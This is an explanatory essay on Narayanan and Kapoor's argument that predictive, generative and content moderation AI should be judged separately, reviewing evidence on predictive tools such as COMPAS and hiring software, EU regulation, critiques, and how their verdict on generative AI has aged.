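# Narayanan and Kapoor's case for judging predictive, generative and content moderation AI separately

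## The argument: one word for technologies that differ

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that "artificial intelligence" is an umbrella term for several loosely related technologies. Some of these have improved enormously. Others, in their view, do not work and may never work. Because the technologies share a name, people outside the field struggle to tell them apart. When the pair's book on the subject appeared in 2024, Narayanan was a professor at Princeton University and director of its Center for Information Technology Policy. Kapoor, a former Facebook engineer, was finishing a doctorate there.

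The argument first reached a wide audience in 2019, when Narayanan gave a talk at MIT called *How to recognize AI snake oil*. He said that much of what companies were selling as AI did not and could not work. The slides went viral on Twitter, VentureBeat reports, and Narayanan then started a newsletter with Kapoor and signed a book contract. Princeton University Press published *AI Snake Oil* in September 2024, and a paperback with a new preface and epilogue followed in 2025. By then the newsletter had been renamed AI as Normal Technology. Its post *Start reading the AI Snake Oil book online* traces the new name to the pair's next project, on AI's future effects.

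### The vehicle analogy and the three kinds of AI

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) begin *AI Snake Oil* with an imaginary world in which "vehicle" is the only word for cars, bicycles and spacecraft. People there argue furiously about whether vehicles harm the environment, with one side thinking of bicycles and the other of trucks. After a breakthrough in rocketry, the press reports that vehicles have become faster, and customers ask their dealers when the faster models will arrive. Fraudsters do well because nobody knows what to believe about vehicles. Narayanan and Kapoor write that this description fits our own world if "vehicle" is replaced with "artificial intelligence".

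The analogy is loose in one respect, because rockets and bicycles run on different machinery, while different kinds of AI can share a method. In an interview, Princeton Engineering's *‘AI Snake Oil’*, Kapoor said that the technologies underneath the AI label often have nothing to do with each other. But he and Narayanan pointed out in an early newsletter post that an image generator and a tool for predicting crime both learn patterns from data. The two tools differ most clearly in what they do, who uses them and how they fail.

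The book sorts AI into three main kinds. Generative AI, such as ChatGPT, produces text, images, code, sound or video on request. Predictive AI predicts future outcomes to guide decisions in the present. This definition includes forecasts of when a machine will break down, but Narayanan and Kapoor aim their criticism at predictions about individual people, such as whether an applicant will do well in a job. Content moderation AI detects posts that break a platform's rules and removes, restricts or flags them.

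*Professor Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor Explain AI* (Spike, 2024) introduces a book extract in which Narayanan and Kapoor define AI snake oil as AI that "does not and cannot work as advertised". They accept that software can find broad statistical patterns, for instance that people with jobs are more likely to repay loans, and that this can be useful. The same software becomes snake oil when a vendor promises that it can foresee what a particular borrower will do.

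### The test beneath the categories

In 2019 Narayanan categorized applications differently, by the kind of question a machine had to answer. In his slides, he called the scheme crude and incomplete but useful. It leaves out robotics and game playing.

| 2019 category | Examples | Is there a correct answer? | Verdict in 2019 | Nearest kind in the book |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perception | Face recognition, speech to text, diagnosis from scans | Yes, now | Genuine, rapid progress | None |
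| Automating judgment | Spam filters, hate speech detection, essay grading | Reasonable people dispute it | Imperfect but improving | Content moderation AI |
| Predicting social outcomes | Reoffending, job performance, children at risk | Not yet; it lies in the future | Fundamentally dubious | Predictive AI |

The fourth column follows from the third. Perception tasks have a ground truth, a correct answer against which developers can check the output. For example, two photographs either show the same person or they do not. Given enough labelled pairs and computing power, a model learns the patterns that distinguish one face from another. Automating judgment means training a system to imitate past human decisions, but people disagree about which decisions are right, so Narayanan expected some error to remain permanently. When a system predicts a social outcome, such as how a job applicant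 will perform in their first year, nobody knows the answer because that year has not happened yet.

The AI Snake Oil newsletter post *A sneak peek into the book* shows the older scheme turning into the newer one. It contrasts DALL-E 2, an image generator released in 2022, with COMPAS, a tool for predicting whether a defendant will commit a crime if released before trial. Generative AI had replaced perception as the example of success. In 2019, Narayanan's only example of generative AI had been deepfakes, which he listed under perception while apologizing for the poor fit. The category of automating judgment had narrowed to content moderation, its best-known case.

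The ground-truth test suits the old categories better than the new ones. The post groups image generation with speech transcription as tasks with a ground truth, but a request for a picture of an astronaut riding a horse has no single correct answer. A weaker version of the test still applies, because the person who asked can immediately judge whether the picture is acceptable.

Medical scans raise a different problem. Narayanan listed diagnosis from scans among the tasks at which AI already matched or beat people. The later post describes AI in healthcare as one failure after another, and cites as hype Geoffrey Hinton's 2016 prediction that deep learning would outdo radiologists within five years. The two statements are compatible, since reading a scan is only part of a radiologist's job. But then a hospital can infer from the existence of a ground truth that a model can learn the task,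 and can infer much less about whether the product will succeed on the ward.

The fact that predictions concern the future cannot alone explain why they fail. Developers can test a forecasting tool against past outcomes, and Narayanan and Kapoor accept that weather forecasts have steadily improved. They need a further reason why individual lives are hard to predict, such as sudden shocks or facts that nobody can collect, and supporting it requires evidence about predictive AI in particular.

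### Whether it works and whether it harms

Narayanan raised a different ethical concern about each of the 2019 categories. Inaccuracy made the harms of predicting social outcomes worse. Automated judgment was troubling partly because some error was inevitable. He marked face recognition with an asterisk because its high accuracy was itself an ethical concern.

Murray, in *How to spot real value in AI*, reports a later MIT talk in which Narayanan turned this into two questions for buyers: does the tool work as claimed, and could it cause harm even if it does? Face recognition works as claimed but can still cause harm. If a government uses cameras to follow people through a city, each improvement in the system's accuracy makes the surveillance more effective.

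The second question also applies to predictive AI. Narayanan and Kapoor write that in 2013 the insurer Allstate wanted to set rates in Maryland with a model that would probably have raised its revenue. The model also produced a list of customers facing steep increases, on which people over 62 were drastically overrepresented. It might have worked perfectly well for the company, but Maryland rejected it as discriminatory, and a debate about its accuracy would not have addressed that objection.

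### Borrowed credibility

In the 2019 talk, Narayanan offers a hypothesis for why so many people buy AI that does not work. It starts with a real advance. AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, did something that most experts had thought impossible ten years earlier. The press then reports that "AI" has leapt ahead. The newsletter attributes such coverage to shrunken newsrooms, where rewriting a press release is the cheapest way to fill a page, and Kapoor has complained of articles about "essentially glorified Excel spreadsheets" with pictures of the Terminator. A vendor with an unrelated product then calls it AI too. The buyer, who has read about the advance and cannot inspect the product, credits the vendor for somebody else's work.

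Narayanan and Kapoor often use video-interview software as an example. An applicant records answers to set questions, sometimes in as little as thirty seconds, and the software analyses voice, speech, gestures and facial expressions to produce a personality profile. Narayanan called one such product "an elaborate random number generator". According to the book, the companies that claim to do this have released no verifiable evidence that their products work.

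In 2021 the German public broadcaster Bayerischer Rundfunk tested one of these tools, from the Munich start-up Retorio. The broadcaster's *Blackbox Reporting* (2023) describes the method. Reporters made several hundred clips and changed one factor at a time. In one set, an actress gave the same answers in the same style while wearing different outfits. In the other, video producers digitally altered recordings of a varied group of people. Quartz reports that the software rated one actor significantly less neurotic when a bookshelf appeared behind him. An actress's conscientiousness score fell by nearly 10 points when she wore glasses. Darkening another actress's video lowered four of her five scores.

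Narayanan (2025), in *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, recalls the result slightly differently, saying that the bookshelf and the glasses each produced much higher scores. Whether the scores rose or fell hardly matters, because the person and the answers had not changed, so a measure of personality should not have changed either. The experiment covered only one product and did not track anyone's performance in a job, but a score that changes because of a bookshelf is unlikely to predict job performance well.

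Other tests support the same conclusion. Hilke Schellmann, a journalist for MIT Technology Review, read a German Wikipedia entry aloud in response to questions from two other interview systems. One gave Schellmann 6 out of 9 for English, and the other rated Schellmann a 73% match for the job. A University of Cambridge team built an imitation of this kind of software, and its readings change with lighting, clothing and background. Because it is an imitation, it demonstrates the weakness but adds no evidence about any commercial product.

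The hiring market also has vendors and buyers of the kind the hypothesis requires. Drage and Mackereth (2022), in *Does AI Debias Recruitment?*, studied the marketing of Retorio, myInterview and HireVue and found white papers that used scientific language to promote a product. Privacy International's *Humanless Resources?*, an investigation of two recruitment platforms, describes recruiters who must trust software with little or no insight into how it produces its scores. Neither work shows that enthusiasm about AI elsewhere led anyone to buy hiring software.

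### Evidence that the label helps to sell

Experiments on the word itself provide more direct evidence. For *Look! It's a Computer Program! It's an Algorithm! It's AI!* (2021), researchers asked people about automated decision systems under different names. The average competence rating was 4.01 for "artificial intelligence" and 3.44 for "statistical model", with "algorithm" and "automated system" in between. The name therefore had some effect, but in a second study the task also made a large difference. People gave a "statistical model" an average fairness rating of 4.05 when it evaluated workers and 5.56 when it assigned them work.

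*Human Learning about AI* (2024) bears on the first step, the real advance. It reports laboratory experiments testing the hypothesis that people treat AI's successes at tasks humans find hard, and its failures at tasks humans find easy, as highly informative about its overall performance. Go is hard for humans, so anyone who reasons this way will expect a machine that wins at Go to manage an ordinary task like assessing a job applicant.

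People also extend their distrust of one AI system to others. Longoni, Cian and Kyung (2023), in *Algorithmic Transference*, ran 13 preregistered studies with 3,724 participants, mostly about government services. After learning that one algorithm had failed, participants expected a different algorithm to fail, and they generalized in this way more readily about algorithms than about human officials. The researchers attribute this to people seeing AI systems as much more alike than human beings are. One study tested whether stressing the differences between AI systems would remove the effect, and the researchers cite it as evidence for their explanation. *The AI Double Standard* (2024) examines the same question for moral blame, and notes an older finding that people often prefer human advice even when an algorithm performs better.

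These results support Narayanan and Kapoor's objection to grouping different technologies together more firmly than they support the idea that the word "AI" helps sell products. The label may give a bad product some of AlphaGo's good reputation, but it also damages the reputation of good products by associating them with the failures of COMPAS.

Evidence about purchases is thinner. According to the newsletter, research has found that investors and corporate clients are swayed by AI claims they do not inspect closely. In March 2024 the US Securities and Exchange Commission announced that two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, would pay a combined $400,000 over false and misleading statements about their use of AI. Three months later it charged the founder of Joonko, a recruitment start-up that advertised AI, with defrauding investors of at least $21 million, although the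 central allegations concerned customers and revenue. Such cases show that firms thought the term "AI" worth lying about, but not how many buyers they won by doing so.

### Buyers who do not care

Narayanan and Kapoor have a second explanation, which fits poorly with the first. In 2025, Narayanan restated a hypothesis from the book that employers buy unproven hiring tools because "they simply don't care". Ordinary interviews are also poor at identifying good workers, so an employer who replaces them with something close to a lottery may lose very little. The software saves money, offers a defence if a rejected applicant sues, and spares managers from admitting that they do not know how to hire.

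In Hendrix's interview *AI Snake Oil* (2024), for Tech Policy Press, Narayanan said more generally that broken AI appeals to broken institutions. A personnel department with a thousand applications for one post needs to cut them to ten, and from its point of view a random number generator meets that need.

The market's behaviour is fairly consistent with buyers being indifferent to whether these tools work. Vendors advertise bias audits, which help clients in court, but Narayanan knows of no vendor that has allowed an independent audit of whether its scores predict anything. Buyers who had been fooled and cared about it would presumably ask for such an audit. Drage and Mackereth note that when HireVue dropped AI analysis of video after an external audit, other companies took its place.

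If this is right, teaching personnel managers the difference between generative and predictive AI will change few purchases. Narayanan suggests that the pretence of cutting-edge technology serves as cover, which works only while somebody believes it, perhaps the chief executive, a judge or the applicants. Clearer words could still do some good by reaching those people, even where the buyer is not fooled. Similarly, social media companies build much of the best AI themselves, and Kapoor told Hendrix that false promises do not fool them. But they benefit from their audience's confusion, as when Mark Zuckerberg assured the US Congress in 2018 that AI tools would deal with hate speech, fake news and election interference alike.

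### Whether lumping distorts policy

Narayanan and Kapoor think the single word also misdirects legislators. Narayanan told Princeton Engineering that generative AI gets most of policymakers' attention, although predictive AI makes far more of the decisions that alter people's lives. In *Artificial or 'Super Intelligent'?*, written after President Trump urged the United Nations to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", Sinha (2026) argues more broadly that loose and humanlike vocabulary derails legal and policy frameworks, but grants that regulators recognise AI as an umbrella term.

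European Union law poses a problem for the strong form of this claim. The EU passed a single "AI Act" but wrote different rules within it for different kinds of AI. Hiring software and credit scoring fall under the Act's rules for high-risk uses, while general-purpose models, which can each be used for many tasks, have their own chapter. Moderation by platforms comes mainly under another law, the Digital Services Act, whether a person or a machine removes the post. This division is close to the book's three kinds, and hiring software was already on the high-risk list in the draft that Drage and Mackereth discussed in 2022.

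The EU's duties for providers of general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025, but those for high-risk systems have been delayed. An amendment called the Digital Omnibus, in force since July 27, 2026, postponed them to December 2, 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit, and to August 2, 2028 for AI inside products that already have their own safety rules, as The National Law Review reported that month in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. So the kind of AI that Narayanan and Kapoor consider most harmful to ordinary people is getting its rules last. It is hard to blame vocabulary for the delay, since the legislators who granted it were already working with separate categories. The EU could distinguish chatbots from hiring tools without a new word, though the claim about attention may still hold.

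### Who controls the technology

In *AI Scams Are the Point*, published in The New Republic, the left-wing reviewer Edward Ongweso Jr. grants that the book clears up confusion and deflates hype. But he thinks classifying AI by function addresses the wrong question because it neglects who controls AI and to what ends. While the book's history of neural networks focuses on excitable researchers and disappointed funders, Ongweso recounts that the US Navy paid for the first Perceptron machine, an early neural network, in 1958, and that the CIA used it in the 1960s to identify military targets.

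Narayanan and Kapoor trace demand for snake oil to failing institutions with misguided incentives. Ongweso replies that police forces and border agencies are often working as intended. They may want predictive AI for surveillance and social control whether or not it predicts anything, in which case evidence of inaccuracy will not deter them.

Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) discuss power in *AI Snake Oil*. They treat the exploitation of the low-paid workers who label data and review harmful material as a serious present harm, and take the labour movement of the Industrial Revolution as a model. They recommend organising in workplaces against harmful predictive AI, regulation with safeguards against capture by industry, and partial lotteries for jobs, grants and college places. According to the publisher's description, the book also warns about a world in which largely unaccountable technology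 companies continue to control AI. In 2019, Narayanan had already listed a "massive transfer of power" from workers and experts to such companies among the harms of predicting social outcomes.

Narayanan and Kapoor write in their book that people who object to AI in hiring can simply apply elsewhere. The reviewer, Ongweso, calls this naive, and Narayanan's other statements support the criticism. Narayanan has since written that employers use these tools mostly for lower-paid work, such as retail and call centres, and he told Princeton Engineering that an applicant may meet the same vendor's software, and the same rejection, at one company after another. Sorting AI by function can help that applicant see that the score is probably worthless, but getting rid of it takes some power over the employer, and the categories are little help with that.

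## Predictive AI: why the authors say it fails

Narayanan and Kapoor's case against predictive AI hardened over five years. In the 2019 talk, Narayanan made what he called his key claim, that AI is not substantially better at predicting social outcomes than scoring people by hand on a few facts. By 2023, he and Kapoor were arguing, with two colleagues, that nobody should use such predictions to decide people's futures without first justifying the practice. In their 2024 book, Narayanan and Kapoor add that predictive AI will probably never work.

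These claims need different kinds of evidence. Comparing complicated models with simple ones can test Narayanan's 2019 claim. The demand for justification depends on what happens when an institution acts on a prediction, and it could stand even if the model were accurate. Proving that predictive AI will never work would require showing that better data and methods cannot help much.

### What counts as predictive optimization

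In *Against Predictive Optimization*, Wang, Kapoor and colleagues (2023) object to a practice they named predictive optimization, in which machine learning is used to predict a future outcome and somebody uses the prediction to make a decision about the individual concerned.

They illustrate the definition with four hypothetical college admissions systems. The first college uses a hand-written rule, with no machine learning, and admits everyone with a high enough test score and at least one extracurricular activity. The second trains a model on its admissions officers' past decisions, which automates their judgment but doesn't predict outcomes. The third uses machine learning to rank high schools by how well their students are likely to do and admits students from the best ones, so its predictions are about schools. Only the fourth college practises predictive optimization. Its model predicts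 each applicant's grade average at the end of the first year, and the college admits applicants with a high chance of success.

The definition is narrower than Narayanan's 2019 category of predicting social outcomes. That category included predictive policing, but the definition excludes software that sends officers to a neighbourhood, because it makes no decision about a particular person. The definition excludes forecasts of elections and other world events for the same reason.

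### Complicated models against simple ones

Narayanan's main evidence in 2019 was the Fragile Families Challenge, a prediction contest built on a long-running study of children born in large US cities around 2000. Researchers had collected data at birth and at ages 1, 3, 5, 9 and 15. The organisers gave contestants 12,942 variables about 4,242 families and asked them to predict six outcomes when the child was 15: the child's grade average and grit, whether the family suffered eviction or material hardship, and whether the main caregiver lost a job or took part in job training. Contestants trained their models on the true outcomes for some families, and the organisers scored the models on families whose outcomes they had held back.

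Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues, including Narayanan, published the results in 2020 in *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration*. They scored the 160 teams by R², which is 0 for a model that does no better than guessing the average for everybody and 1 for a perfect model. The best models reached about 0.2 for material hardship and grades, and close to 0 for the other four outcomes. An R² of 0.2 means that squared errors were a fifth lower than with that guess, which makes the typical error only about a tenth smaller. A regression on four variables chosen by experts did almost as well. The size of the errors depended strongly on the family being predicted and only weakly on the technique.

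This supports the 2019 claim well, at least for survey data of this kind, but it doesn't explain why the models did so poorly. Sara McLanahan, whose study supplied the data, told Princeton's public affairs school (Princeton SPIA, 2020) that either luck plays a major role in people's lives or social scientists' theories are missing important variables. She thought it was too early to know which. In *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks*, Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues (2024) looked for the causes through interviews with 40 families from the study. Unless luck is the main cause, the contest doesn't suggest that predictive AI will never work.

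Narayanan's other example was COMPAS, a tool that predicts reoffending. He cited a 2018 study by Julia Dressel and Hany Farid in which COMPAS, using 137 features, was right about 65% of the time. A formula that used only age and number of prior offences was right about 67% of the time.

If police rearrest 450 of 1,000 defendants, COMPAS would classify about 650 of the 1,000 correctly, and the two-feature formula about 670. Tossing a coin would get about 500 right. Always predicting no new arrest would get 550 right without any information about the defendants, but it would miss all 450 who are rearrested. COMPAS therefore gets about 100 more right than that constant prediction. The formula's lead of 20 over COMPAS is within the study's margin of error. The figure of 450 is only an assumption, and with 350 rearrests, always predicting no new arrest would be as accurate as COMPAS.

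### Formulas and human experts

A weak forecast may still be better than a human expert's. Recht (2025), in *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making*, reviews almost a century of research comparing the two, much of it prompted by the psychologist Paul Meehl. In 1928 the sociologist Ernest Burgess scored Illinois prisoners by counting how many of 21 favourable factors each one had. The count predicted success and failure on parole at least as well as two prison psychiatrists did. In a later meta-analysis of 136 comparisons between mechanical rules and clinicians, the rules were ahead by roughly five percentage points or more in 46%, about level in 48%, and substantially behind in fewer than 6%.

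In the notes to his talk, Narayanan grants that experts are noisy. Different people, or the same person on different days, give very different answers to the same case, and a formula removes that noise. He replies that this is a reason to use a formula rather than AI, since a manual scoring rule is usually just as accurate and anybody can read it. That is a good answer to the makers of COMPAS, but it is less help to a defendant, because a formula based on age and prior offences also predicts arrests rather than crimes, and a judge can misuse it in the same ways.

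Recht argues that the rules win almost by definition. A forecaster who sees only the recorded data must give the same prediction, p, to everybody whose data are identical. If the outcome occurs for a share q of that group, the group's average squared error is q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p², which is smallest when p equals q. By this measure, the best forecast is the group's rate, which past records can estimate as long as the future resembles the past. An expert with the same data can at most match that forecast.

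To do better than a formula, an expert has to notice something outside the data. Meehl's example was a professor who goes to the cinema on 90% of Fridays but has just broken a leg. Studies in Meehl's tradition are strong evidence that formulas predict more accurately than experts on average. They do not measure whether the resulting decisions are better, and Recht notes that judges and doctors often weigh benefits that the average leaves out.

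### Seven ways to go wrong

Wang and colleagues studied predictive optimization, the use of predictions about people to make decisions about them. They reviewed 387 news articles, academic papers, reports and web pages, found 47 potential cases, and examined eight that were consequential, widespread and reasonably well documented. These cases covered pretrial release, child maltreatment, hiring, student dropout, credit, suicide, medical risk and life insurance. The developers commonly promised accuracy, fairness and efficiency, but Wang and colleagues argued that seven flaws undermined those promises.

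An accurate prediction can still lead to a bad decision. If a court sets higher bail for a defendant because of a high risk score, the bail itself can make a new offence more likely. Focusing on risk scores also draws attention away from other remedies, such as reminding defendants of their court dates, which reduces the number who fail to appear.

Developers often cannot measure what they care about, so they predict a stand-in. Optum's ImpactPro was supposed to find patients with the greatest health needs, but as Wang and colleagues explain, it predicted health costs. These costs can be low even for very ill people if they have poor access to care.

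The people in the training data may also differ from the people the system later judges. Developers built the Public Safety Assessment, a pretrial tool, using 1.5 million cases from 300 US jurisdictions. In some places that adopted it, violent reoffending is less than a tenth as common as in those data. The tool's risk thresholds are very inaccurate there, so courts detain too many people.

Wang and colleagues also point to the limits of prediction itself, citing a tool that Epic, a large American health technology company, released in 2017 to warn hospitals of sepsis, a life-threatening condition. Epic claimed an AUC between 0.76 and 0.83. AUC is the probability that the tool gives a higher score to a patient who develops sepsis than to one who does not, so a coin toss would achieve 0.5. A 2021 study measured 0.63, meaning that the tool ranked about 63 of every 100 pairs of such patients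 correctly, when Epic had claimed at least 76. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025), a working paper that Narayanan and Kapoor co-wrote, adds that the tool missed 67% of patients with sepsis while raising alerts on 18% of all hospital patients. Epic eventually stopped selling the one-size-fits-all version.

The Epic case is better evidence against trusting a vendor's figures than against prediction in general. Sepsis is a bodily process, and Liu, Raji and colleagues mention other warning systems that have done better. One worked at a second location, and hospital deaths fell after another was introduced.

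Differences between groups cause another problem, which is partly mathematical. A score is calibrated if it means the same level of risk for everyone who receives it. When two groups have different rates of re-arrest, a calibrated score cannot also have the same false positive rate for both, which is the share of harmless people it wrongly marks as dangerous. COMPAS makes this error more often for Black defendants. Developers can choose which standard of fairness to meet, but they cannot meet both when re-arrest rates differ. Oregon withdrew a child-welfare tool after critics found racial bias in a similar one used in Allegheny County.

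People also need a way to contest mistakes, and providing one takes up staff time that automation was meant to save. In 2013 the Netherlands introduced an algorithm to detect welfare fraud, which led to false accusations against 30,000 parents. Some ended up with debts of hundreds of thousands of euros. Many of the decisions were based on incorrect data, but the parents had no recourse, and the scandal brought down the government. The case fits the definition of predictive AI only loosely, because detecting fraud is not quite predicting the future. Decisions without appeal are also dangerous in other kinds of automation.

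Finally, people adapt to whatever earns a good score. A proposed system for allocating donated kidneys, called LYFT, would have favoured patients with the most years to gain from a transplant. Patients whose kidneys failed at a younger age would have had a better chance of getting one, which would have given people with kidney disease a reason not to look after themselves. This was partly why the proposal was rejected, so nobody saw whether patients would respond that way. LYFT was also rejected for its inaccuracy. Its AUC was 0.68, so it would wrongly predict which of two patients would live longer 32% of the time.

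### Who has to prove what

Wang and colleagues report that all seven flaws apply to all eight systems. They rate the evidence as concrete for 22 of the 56 combinations of flaw and system, and as partial or circumstantial for the other 34, including all seven for the life insurance tool. They attribute the gaps in evidence to secretive developers and a lack of research. In the newsletter post *AI cannot predict the future. But companies keep trying (and failing)*, Narayanan and Kapoor say that the team chose the seven flaws after reading over 100 papers on the shortcomings of AI in decisions about people. A survey put together this way can show that the flaws are common among prominent systems, but not how often predictive optimization fails overall.

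Wang and colleagues conclude from this survey that people should presume a new decision system is illegitimate until its developer shows otherwise, because the flaws recur and resist technical fixes. They argue that a system is legitimate only if it delivers the accuracy, fairness and efficiency its developer promises. At present, civil society groups have to demonstrate harm one system at a time. To help shift the burden of proof to developers, the team wrote 27 questions for them to answer before deployment.

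The presumption is weaker where little is at stake. A travel agency that predicts who may want a holiday and sends them advertisements needs hardly any defence. A court that detains people before trial needs a strong one, because defendants cannot go elsewhere. Even a flawed system may be legitimate if every alternative is worse. One alternative is to use broad public categories, as the United States did when it gave scarce COVID-19 vaccines to health workers and older people first. People could understand those categories, argue about them and plan around them.

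The computer scientist Jon Kleinberg and his colleagues had defended prediction in 2015 with the example of an umbrella. Carrying one does not affect the weather, so you only need to predict rain to decide whether to take it. They thought many policy decisions were like this, including who should receive a new hip or knee, since a patient who dies soon after surgery endures the recovery for little benefit. They estimated that giving the riskiest 10% of these operations to other eligible patients would avert 10,512 futile ones. The change would also postpone surgery for 38,533 people who would not have died.

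Wang and colleagues answer that the model would therefore be wrong about nearly four patients for every one it got right. It also treats patients with the same risk of death as if they would benefit equally, and ignores whether they would take the chance. Their reply shows that surgery is much less like carrying an umbrella than it first appears, but not that the present allocation is better, because the operations would go to other people who need them. Wang and colleagues also concede that their objection weakens if a hospital reallocates only the operations of the riskiest 1% of patients.

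Modest accuracy can be useful when mistakes do little harm. In *The Value of Prediction in Identifying the Worst-Off*, Fischer-Abaigar, Kern and Perdomo (2025) trained a model on German administrative records to predict how long jobseekers would stay unemployed. Its R² was only 0.15, below the best Fragile Families scores. An employment office that used the model to select 10% of jobseekers for extra support would reach 28% of those heading for long-term unemployment, compared with 10% if it chose at random. Selecting 25% would reach 56%, compared with 25% at random. The calculation assumes that selecting someone by mistake does no harm, which is reasonable for job counselling but false for detention.

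The same study gives Narayanan's 2019 claim some support. A decision tree small enough to fit on a sheet of paper identified almost as many of the people at risk as the complicated model did. In the conditions most such programmes face, a small increase in the number of people the office could screen did more good than an equally small gain in accuracy.

Predictions have also sometimes improved people's lives. Liu, Raji and colleagues cite a six-year randomized trial at Georgia State University, in which advising guided by student data raised the graduation rate by 7 percentage points. They also cite a study of Wisconsin's dropout warning system that found weak effects or none. Georgia State's students received advice along with the predictions, so the trial does not show that the predictions alone caused the gain. It does show that a programme built around predictions can succeed, which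 is hard to reconcile with the general claim that predictive AI does not work.

### Whether newer research moves the ceiling

The strongest evidence that it does comes from Wolfram (2025), *Large language models predict cognition and education*, which used essays by people born in Britain in one week of 1958. At age 11 they had written about 250 words imagining their lives at 25. Wolfram converted the essays into numbers with a language model and predicted how much education the writers had completed by 33. The essays alone gave an R² of 0.26, and adding teachers' assessments and genetic data raised it to 0.38. A model based mainly on family background, similar to the Fragile Families benchmark, gave an R² of 0.18. Wolfram's study and Fragile Families are not directly comparable, since they predict different outcomes for different populations, but an R² of about 0.2 no longer looks like a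 natural limit.

*LifeSentence* (Liu, Xi and colleagues, 2026) trained a language model on the life events of about 65,000 people from a German household survey, then tested how well it could predict a person's next event and their age when it happened. The model predicted the right event 61.6% of the time, against 58.2% for XGBoost, a standard method that combines many decision trees. It got both the event and the age right 35.3% of the time, against 15.0% for XGBoost and 8.6% for logistic regression. This is a counterexample to the 2019 claim, although some of the events are easy to foresee. For example, someone who starts military service will almost always finish it next. It is harder to predict how well a stranger will do a job, which is what an employer wants to know.

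*Births are difficult to predict* (Sivak, Cantrell and colleagues, September 2026), which Kapoor co-wrote, describes the closest successor to the Fragile Families Challenge. In this contest, 147 researchers predicted which Dutch residents aged 18 to 45 would have a child within three years. Some used a survey with 1,382 known outcomes, and others used government registers covering nearly six million people. The organisers scored the predictions by F1, which has a maximum of 1 and is high only if a model finds most of the people who have a child and is usually right when it predicts one.

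The best register model scored 0.59. A fine-tuned language model and a transformer trained on life histories each scored 0.57, slightly below a conventional set of decision trees. The best survey model scored 0.76, or 0.63 after an adjustment for births being more common in the survey sample. A prediction based only on people's own answers about whether and when they intended to have a child scored 0.64 without that adjustment, and most of the survey models did not beat it.

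A basic regression on age, education, partnership and existing children did much worse, scoring 0.19 on the registers and 0.25 on the survey. This appears to contradict Narayanan's claim about simple scoring, but the comparison probably exaggerates the advantage of the complicated models. The regression predicted a birth only when the probability passed 50%, while several teams adjusted their cut-offs to raise their scores.

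Sivak and colleagues also estimated how much of the error was due to luck. They simulated chance in conception, pregnancy loss and contraceptive failure, and found that even a model with perfect knowledge of people's intentions would score between 0.86 and 0.94 on the survey. This chance accounts for between a quarter and somewhat more than half of the best survey model's shortfall from a perfect score, depending on how many births result from contraceptive failure. The rest could come from missing information, or from luck in work, health and relationships, which the simulation left out. More data of the same kind would probably not help much, since the register model improved little after the first 100,000 people.

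The limit on predictive accuracy has therefore risen, mostly where researchers found more revealing information, and the claim that predictive AI will never work is stronger than the evidence supports. But employers and courts may find it hard to benefit. The British children had nothing to gain from their essays, and the Dutch adults had little reason to mislead a survey about their plans, whereas a job applicant who knows that a model will read the answer has a strong reason to write whatever will score well.

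## Generative AI and content moderation AI: two different verdicts

Narayanan and Kapoor judged generative AI much more favorably than predictive AI. In *AI Snake Oil* they described its progress as "genuine and remarkable", though they thought the products were immature, unreliable and prone to misuse. They compared releasing these tools, in the short run, to giving everyone in the world a free buzzsaw, but they were cautiously optimistic about the long run. They used chatbots themselves, both for chores such as formatting citations and for tasks they could not otherwise have done, like understanding a jargon-filled paper from an unfamiliar field.

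Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI already does much of the work of content moderation well, but argue that it cannot settle what people should be free to post.

### How chatbots get things wrong

Developers train a chatbot on a huge amount of text, mostly from the web. The model learns statistical patterns in that text and uses them to produce new text. This procedure does not guarantee that the new text is true. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that the model does not necessarily retain what was in its training data, and that it can produce a fluent sentence even when it lacks a fact.

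In a 2023 promotional video, Google's chatbot Bard credited the James Webb Space Telescope with the first picture of a planet outside the solar system. An astrophysicist pointed out the mistake, and Google's market value fell by about $100 billion.

Bard's mistake was easier to catch than a wrong prediction about a person because anybody could already look up the correct answer. An employer who rejects an applicant because of a low score never finds out how that applicant would have done. A chatbot user also sees the answer before acting on it and can ignore it, whereas a rejected applicant may not even know there was a score.

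Checking AI-generated text takes knowledge, though. Narayanan and Kapoor mention mushroom foraging guides written by AI and sold on Amazon, in which an error could kill a reader who trusts it. People who buy such a guide because they cannot tell the species apart would struggle to spot the error.

Narayanan and Kapoor consider generative AI especially open to misuse because using a chatbot well takes effort and practice, while using it badly takes very little. The seller of a mushroom guide earns the same money whether or not the guide is accurate. They also cite news websites that published error-filled financial advice and refused to stop using AI after the errors came to light. People who sell junk books may know how poor the books are and profit anyway, whereas an employer who buys a useless hiring tool may have been fooled.

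Making generative models more accurate would not resolve every objection to them. Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of search engines replacing their lists of links with ready-made answers. Even if every answer were correct, the company would be rewriting other websites' work without sending them readers or revenue.

### How the 2024 verdict has aged

In their book, Narayanan and Kapoor said ChatGPT was good at writing snippets of code. As of late 2026, that badly understates what models can do. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures a model's "time horizon", which is how long skilled humans need for tasks that the model completes half the time. In March 2025 the longest horizon it had measured was about an hour, mostly on software tasks. Horizons have kept doubling since then, each time within months.

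A product that can do several hours of a programmer's work on its own is hard to call immature. But by definition, a model fails about half the tasks that are as long as its horizon. A company that gives it ten such tasks should expect about five failures, and someone has to find them. This may be quick if the work comes with tests that a programmer can run, but checking a long market report properly can take almost as long as writing it.

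"Immature" is therefore out of date, at least for software. "Unreliable" still applies, although the problem has shifted from short answers that anybody can look up to long pieces of work that few people have time to check. The warning about misuse also holds, because it never depended on the output being bad, and better models make fraud more convincing. Narayanan and Kapoor were right to be optimistic about the technology itself, though probably too cautious.

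### Two ways to find a forbidden post

Narayanan told Hendrix that platforms have relied on automated moderation for well over a decade because they receive far more posts than people could review.

The simpler method is fingerprint matching. People first identify a forbidden file, such as a known image of child abuse, and software converts it into a short code, called a fingerprint, which is stored in a database. When a user uploads a picture, the platform computes its fingerprint and checks the database for a match. Designers choose fingerprints that barely change when somebody crops or compresses the file, so the system can still recognize slightly edited copies. YouTube's Content ID uses this approach to find copyrighted material. Matching works well on copies but cannot find material that nobody has catalogued.

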